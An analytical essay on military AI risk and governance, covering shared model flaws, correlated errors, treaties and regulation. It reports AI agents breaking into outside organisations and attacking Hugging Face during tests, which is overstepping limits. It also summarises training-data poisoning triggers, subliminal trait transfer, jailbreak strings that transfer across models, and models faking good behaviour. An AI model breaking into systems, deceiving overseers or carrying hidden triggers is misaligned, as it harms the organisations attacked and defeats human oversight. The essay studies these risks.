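Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a flaw. In 1975 the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that two systems can each do the same job, and that each fails with probability p. A fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The rest happen independently. The chance that both fail is then approximately

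P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01, the results are:

| β | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 time |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | about 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | about 50 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

A shared cause of failure matters relatively more as individual systems become more reliable. If each system's probability of failure, p, falls to 0.001 and the share of failures due to the common cause, β, stays at 0.1, two systems are about 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. Adding a backup with the same shared cause helps little. At p = 0.01, a third such system reduces the chance that all of them fail from 0.00108 to about 0.001, whereas the chance for three independent systems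 would be one in a million.

The formula applies directly when one model checks another's work, such as when a second model reviews the first's reading of satellite images. It applies less directly to an insurance office, a power grid and a targeting cell, because none is a backup for the others. But if all three use the same model, a bad update could affect them on the same day, as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers in both airports and hospitals. The supplier's engineers would then have to help everyone at once.

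Most flaws would not appear everywhere at once, because the model gets different questions in each setting. An attacker could change that by planting a trigger. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents planted in training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the largest model they tested was much smaller than a frontier model, but an attacker who planted such a trigger in a widely used model could choose when it failed.

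Sharing models makes it harder to rank settings, because a single training flaw could cause small losses at thousands of companies and 500 deaths when a military targeting cell uses the model. Lab tests alone could miss how commanders use the model, but other customers would still have the flaw if testing happened only in the military.

### How similar are models from different companies?

Buying from several suppliers would help more if their models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On four-option questions, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and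 more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is not an estimate of β. Nobody appears to have measured β for military uses. The result still suggests that a Gemini check on ChatGPT's work is less useful than people might assume, particularly if both models are very good.

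Some newer evidence suggests that models from different companies can behave alike. In Payne's 2026 nuclear crisis games, models from three companies never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though the rules they shared may have encouraged this. In the same year, AI agents from four companies broke into outside organisations during tests. Some of those cases involved badly configured test environments, so they show common mistakes by testers as well as common tendencies in the models.

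Models can also pass on traits in ways that people can't see. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before that training. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, so the risk is mostly within a company's own family of models or among models derived from the same open model. A contractor that trained a military model on the output of a commercial model from the same family could pass on a flaw even if staff read every line of the data.

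### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had produced it with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

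An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air.

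Officials caught the error only at the last moment, according to Israel National News, after they rechecked the report and learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo. No public account names them or explains why they rechecked it, so it is hard to judge how much luck was involved. A routine check would also catch the next such report, but one officer's private doubt might not.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the manifest information came from, answered its questions. The claim about war is one person's judgment, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. But aircraft were in the air because of a false statement that nobody had checked well enough.

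The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Many readers would be suspicious of a claim that looked like a chatbot's answer, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of a trained analyst. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* similarly notes that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

Nobody lost control of the chatbot, which answered when asked and would have stopped if the analyst had closed the window. The error was a malfunction, and CNN presented it as a more immediate danger than AI going out of control. But the case shows a weakness in judging a setting by the system's access and permissions. The chatbot was an office tool with no permission to move a ship or an aircraft, yet it became part of a military operation when an analyst put its answer into a report, without any engineer changing the software.

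It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a government one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the difference may not have mattered much, since commercial chatbots are known to invent facts. Lawyers in several countries have submitted court papers that cited cases a chatbot had made up. One source told CNN that there had been other such errors in the intelligence agencies since they started using these tools.

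### Do civilian users find the flaws first?

Wide civilian use can make military AI safer because many more people can notice a fault. OpenAI said in 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A flaw that appeared once in 10 million prompts would show up about 250 times a day. If GenAI.mil handled 40 million prompts in its first five months, the same flaw would have appeared there about four times, probably to four people who didn't know each other. Such flaws would stay hidden for much longer in a model that only the military used.

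This advantage applies to ordinary faults, such as bad arithmetic or invented references, but people have known about invented references for years and the analyst's report still went out. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it or warns the people who rely on the model. Hindustan Times reports experts' concern that parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for checking the tools' output.

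Civilian use also provides little evidence about faults that only military work would trigger, since few members of the public ask a chatbot to interpret intercepted radio messages or choose between targets. The military's versions may differ as well, because suppliers can loosen safeguards so that a model refuses fewer lawful requests, and officials can connect it to classified data. Even very wide civilian use provides little evidence about how a model changed in these ways will behave.

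Classified networks also make it harder to check a model after deployment. The government ended up accepting that Anthropic couldn't change its model once it was deployed, and a supplier that can't change a model presumably can't monitor it either. OpenAI eventually learned what its agents were doing through monitoring tools and a conversation with Hugging Face. On a classified network, the supplier would depend on military staff to notice a similar problem and be allowed to describe it.

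Civilian access also helps enemies find weaknesses. A spy once had to capture a weapon to study its software, but anyone can subscribe to a commercial model or download an open one and look for inputs that mislead it. In 2023 researchers developed strings of text that got past the safeguards of two open models, and some of the same strings worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Companies have improved their defences since, but an enemy who finds a weakness in the public version would have good reason to try it on the military one.

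Sharing models between armed forces and civilians probably reduces accidental errors in routine work, where millions of users in effect test the models. But it probably increases the risk from deliberate attacks, and from misalignment that a model shows only in unusual situations. Nobody has measured either effect, so I would not trust a ranking that assumed they cancel out.

### Would narrower models be safer?

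One proposed remedy is to give armed forces small models built for particular tasks. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an essay by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, argues that a general model might organise the work but that tested, specialised tools should do it. Officials would approve a model for one use at a time instead of declaring it safe for government. In the ship case, a chatbot could have passed the manifest to a tool that looked up each item in a customs database and returned either an answer or nothing. The analyst's question may have been too vague for such a lookup, but an empty result would have been safer than an invented one.

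Narrow models are also easier to test. Testers can run a ship-recognition program through the thousands of trials needed to show that failures are rare, but nobody can list every question people might ask a chatbot. A ship-recognition program also can't break into a company's servers or write a persuasive report, so misalignment is much less of a worry.

Some people who argue that the military should use specialized models also sell them. Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, told the Daily Caller News Foundation in an interview published by The Western Journal that the military should use small models that run without an internet connection and are trained on its doctrine. His company has raised $17.5 million to make such models and has a Space Force contract. That doesn't make him wrong, but his main example is weak. He blamed the school strike in Minab on a model that had learned from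 old data. But the targeting database still listed the site as a military facility, and a model trained on military doctrine would have read the same entry.

Purpose-built models may not be independent of commercial ones either. EdgeRunner's paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a military model that the company made by further training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Extra training can correct some faults and teach the model military vocabulary, but it starts from a model already shaped by OpenAI's training. Similarly, ChatBIT was built from Llama. Anyone trying to reduce β would need to ask what a model was built from as well as who sold it.

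Building software for a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Patriot missile system's software was built specifically for air defense, yet it classified a British jet as a missile because its criteria were too broad. A separate model for every task would also need its own tests, updates and staff who understand it. Providing these would be difficult for the Pentagon, which has halved the office that oversees its tests.

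Narrow models seem most worthwhile where a wrong answer can quickly lead to a strike, because those tasks are specific enough to test and dangerous enough to justify the cost. But narrow models would not have stopped the analyst with the ship's manifest from opening a general chatbot, and Hegseth's strategy aims to make one available to 3 million people.

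## Where should governance effort go first?

Governments, charities and researchers can't work on every danger at once, and the highest-stakes setting isn't always the best place to spend additional time or money.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to spend money and time, usually judge a problem by its scale (how much good it would do to solve it), its neglect (how little effort it already receives) and its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve). The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expressed this test as a multiplication:

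good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three fractions measure scale, tractability and neglect, in that order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large problem causes 100,000 expected deaths and receives $1 billion a year, while a small one causes 10,000 and receives $50 million. Suppose also that a 1 per cent increase in spending on either problem prevents 0.05 per cent of its deaths. An extra $1 million would then increase spending on the large problem by 0.1 per cent and prevent 5 deaths. The same amount would increase spending on the small problem by 2 per cent and prevent 10 deaths.

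So the next dollar should go to the small problem until its budget reaches $100 million a year. After that, a dollar does equal good on either problem, and the best split is ten dollars for the large problem for every dollar for the small one. The problem that should get money first is not always the one that should get the most.

Figures on how many people work on AI safety and governance are poor. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, some 600 of them on technical research, but his total doesn't show how many worked on military uses. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's rules, says it has more than 125 staff, but some of them promote AI instead of regulating it. The Pentagon's independent testing office is down to 45 posts and has to cover tanks and ships as well as software. Nobody seems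 to have counted the people who work on governing military AI, so claims that it is more neglected than frontier AI are based on impressions.

The formula also treats all effort as interchangeable. A diplomat who knows weapons treaties would be of little use in a lab that studies deceptive models, so the best place for an individual to start depends heavily on their skills.

### Rules for the labs

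Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a systemic risk and, as a last resort, make it withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are probably the strongest powers any public body outside China has over frontier labs.

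The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act have a gap, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear how far those powers would have covered it.

The EU has been slower to regulate particular uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as safety components in power and water supply, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

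The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so states have passed their own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws could be vulnerable, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

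On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. It promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

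Some people inside the labs want more. On 12 September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Two months later his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that people might lose control of a superintelligence. NDTV reported in September that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had quit and warned that AI could kill everyone.

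Evaluators can see what a company is doing, but under these promises they can't order it to stop. Coordinating on pace is more ambitious, and no company has yet accepted a timetable that a rival or regulator could hold it to.

### An exemption for armies

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not cover targeting software that a company sells only to a defence ministry, but it would cover a police force's use of the same software. Member states wanted this exemption because EU treaties leave national security to them.

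Other rules for AI have similar exemptions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not cover national defence. California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not require developers to plan for what the Pentagon might lawfully do with their models.

The EU AI Act has a military exemption, but its rules on general-purpose models still apply to a company that sells a model to civilians, even if an army uses the model too. The company must look for dangerous flaws in the original model, but nobody acting under the Act would check what the army did next, such as connecting the model to classified data or loosening its refusals.

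The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A 1977 treaty also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. These rules describe what an attack must achieve, but not how many tests a learning system must pass or what an army must do when a supplier updates it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, validate or deploy these systems. National policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 fill part of the gap, but a minister can rewrite them.

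### Five days in Geneva

The main attempt to write new law on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Countries have discussed them there for more than ten years. Before the CCW's latest review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

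The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, and the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text was weakened, though Løvold favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. Supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an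 instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.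 It pointed out that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations, Anews reports.

The lost word probably matters less than campaigners fear. If the conference had agreed to negotiate, Russia could still have blocked the final text, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The bigger obstacle is the consensus rule, which is why Løvold thinks serious states should negotiate outside the CCW. Campaigners and friendly governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, neither of which the United States, Russia or China joined. The mine ban still led many other countries to destroy their stocks, but in 2025 five European states that border Russia began to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and the countries that build the most advanced ones would probably stay out.

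The talks also cover only autonomous weapons, while much of the worry about military AI concerns software that advises people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning in a way that brings risks such as unpredictable escalation, and that helps choose targets or apply lethal force, even if only by giving advice.

| System | Covered by the usual definition of an autonomous weapon? | Extra oversight under Simmons-Edler and colleagues' test? |
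|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks with a trained model | Yes | Yes |
| 1980s drone that homes in on enemy radars by simple rules | Yes | No |
| Language model that ranks targets for an officer | No | Yes |
| Agent that attacks computer networks | No | Not unless it contributes to lethal force |

Their test fits loss of control better, because it covers Maven and excludes older weapons that behave predictably. It would also be harder to get agreement on in Geneva, since it covers the planning software that large armies value most. Neither test covers the escaped cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

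Voluntary declarations are easier to obtain. Sixty countries have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But enthusiasm for such declarations may be fading. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not.

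### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Trump received Xi at the White House, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence".

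Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads the American side. On 10 November he said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

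This goes beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but it is weak in other ways. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even under full compliance, a president's approval of an air campaign would count as human involvement in a major operation, and officers could then approve a thousand strikes a day on software's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

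The incident channel may be more useful, because it requires no trust in the other side's weapons. But governments can only report incidents they know about. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face about a week after the attack began, so a hotline would not have helped during that week. The governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. If an American lab's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would want to know, but the lab's lawyers might not want to tell anyone.

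The announcements promised a formal session of the dialogue in or by November, but there appears to be no public report of one since September. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Labs first

After reading Wang's essay, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that the "top priority in Congress must be to rein in frontier AI labs". VOA reports that she also wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

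The best argument for her order of priorities is that flaws start in AI labs, so one successful intervention at a lab protects armies, utilities and offices at once. There are also few labs to regulate, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, any of which can block an agreement.

Slower development would help armed forces too. If new versions arrived every 180 days instead of every 30, testers would need to run about 17 trials a day instead of 100.

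But the argument covers only flaws that come from labs. The Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, the outdated entry for the school in Minab and the 1979 training tape had nothing to do with training frontier models. Better model training also wouldn't stop a commander from setting a pace that leaves no time to check.

Some of Ansari's demands would also be much easier to meet than others. Congress could require labs to report incidents without knowing how to align a model, and two states already require such reports. A ban on superintelligence would need a definition of the term and, to last, probably China's agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so neither federal law looks likely soon, though a later government could pass a reporting requirement much more easily than a ban.

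### Weapons first

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that autonomous systems in military decision-making deserve particular attention. Such systems could act faster than people can supervise them, and their errors could escalate into war. They also argue that governments tend to regulate when people fear a catastrophe, as they did with nuclear weapons, so fear of military AI could build political support for regulating it.

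Fear can lead to treaties, but a treaty can be weak even when the fear is justified. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The main arguments for starting with weapons are that they cause irreversible harm and that the law governing them is weak. The harm is irreversible, but military law is stronger than civilian law in some respects. A soldier who deliberately attacks civilians can go to prison, while few laws would punish an AI developer whose badly contained agents accidentally broke into another company. Military law is weakest on testing and on software that advises people.

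Treaties look hard to achieve, because Russia and the United States can each block one. National measures look much more tractable. Rehiring the 49 people the Pentagon's testing office lost would cost about $12 million a year, assuming $250,000 each including overheads. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. A later defence secretary could reverse the cut with a memo. Disclosing AI use in nuclear assessments, as Shanahan recommends, would be even cheaper.

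These measures would mostly reduce malfunctions and careless approval, the best-documented military failures. They would do little about a misaligned model that hides its aims.

### Tools that serve both

The third position is that the two kinds of work overlap so much that people should do them together. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, come closest to it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They criticise AI researchers for often concentrating on distant superintelligence and neglecting what armies are doing now, but many of the military dangers they list come from frontier models, including models that fake good behaviour during training.

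Fujimoto and Benz's main argument concerns verification, meaning ways for countries to check that others are keeping a promise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike from outside, and a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Software has no such signature, and researchers can't yet look inside a model and prove to a suspicious foreign expert that it won't escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role instead of only advising, because they might know how to build such a check and arms-control experts don't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly complain that officials wrote the first rules on military AI with little help from scientists.

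AI researchers aren't neutral, though. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they also want to protect their field, because they fear that governments will restrict publications and travel for security reasons. Some researchers work for companies that sell to armies. These interests are a reason to include many kinds of experts, but hardly a reason to leave out the people who know how the models fail.

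Fujimoto and Benz raise the strongest objection themselves. Countries have failed for decades to agree on inspections for biological weapons, because the research is spread around the world, involves private companies and has many peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, and software is even harder to find than germs. But chemicals also have peaceful uses and private makers, and inspectors have visited civilian chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It helps the inspectors that anyone who wants chemical weapons in quantity needs tonnes of particular ingredients.

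The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, since large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting and monitoring computing for military AI only, which they expect to meet less resistance than limits on the whole industry. But armed forces increasingly take finished models from civilian companies. If a company spent 10^26 operations training a model and an army spent 10^23 adapting it, inspectors who watched only the army's computers would see about a thousandth of the work. Monitoring would have to include the labs, and inspectors could then use the same equipment to check whether companies and countries were keeping a promise to slow down. This is the best reason to treat pacing frontier development and controlling military AI as one technical project.

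Procurement is the other shared tool. When a government buys a model, its contract can require the supplier to report incidents during development, hand over test results and help withdraw a faulty version. This needs no treaty or new law, and it covers the model both in the lab and in the army. But a customer that provides about 1 per cent of a company's income can't dictate much by threatening to leave. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were each worth up to $200 million, while OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Officials also have to want these terms, and so far Hegseth has used contracts to demand fewer restrictions.

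Some cooperation needs no inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions and met regularly to discuss close calls. Each side could report strange behaviour by the other's drones without revealing how its own worked. The new US-China channel could develop into something similar if the two governments agreed to include military systems.

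The history of nuclear testing suggests a useful task for researchers in the meantime. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out which nuclear explosions a network of monitoring stations could detect. Their governments argued for five more years, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to detect and the subject of the dispute over inspections. For AI, someone would first have to establish which promises outsiders can check. A large training run is probably detectable from its chips and power use, but there is still no comparable way to tell whether an officer really thought about a target before approving it.
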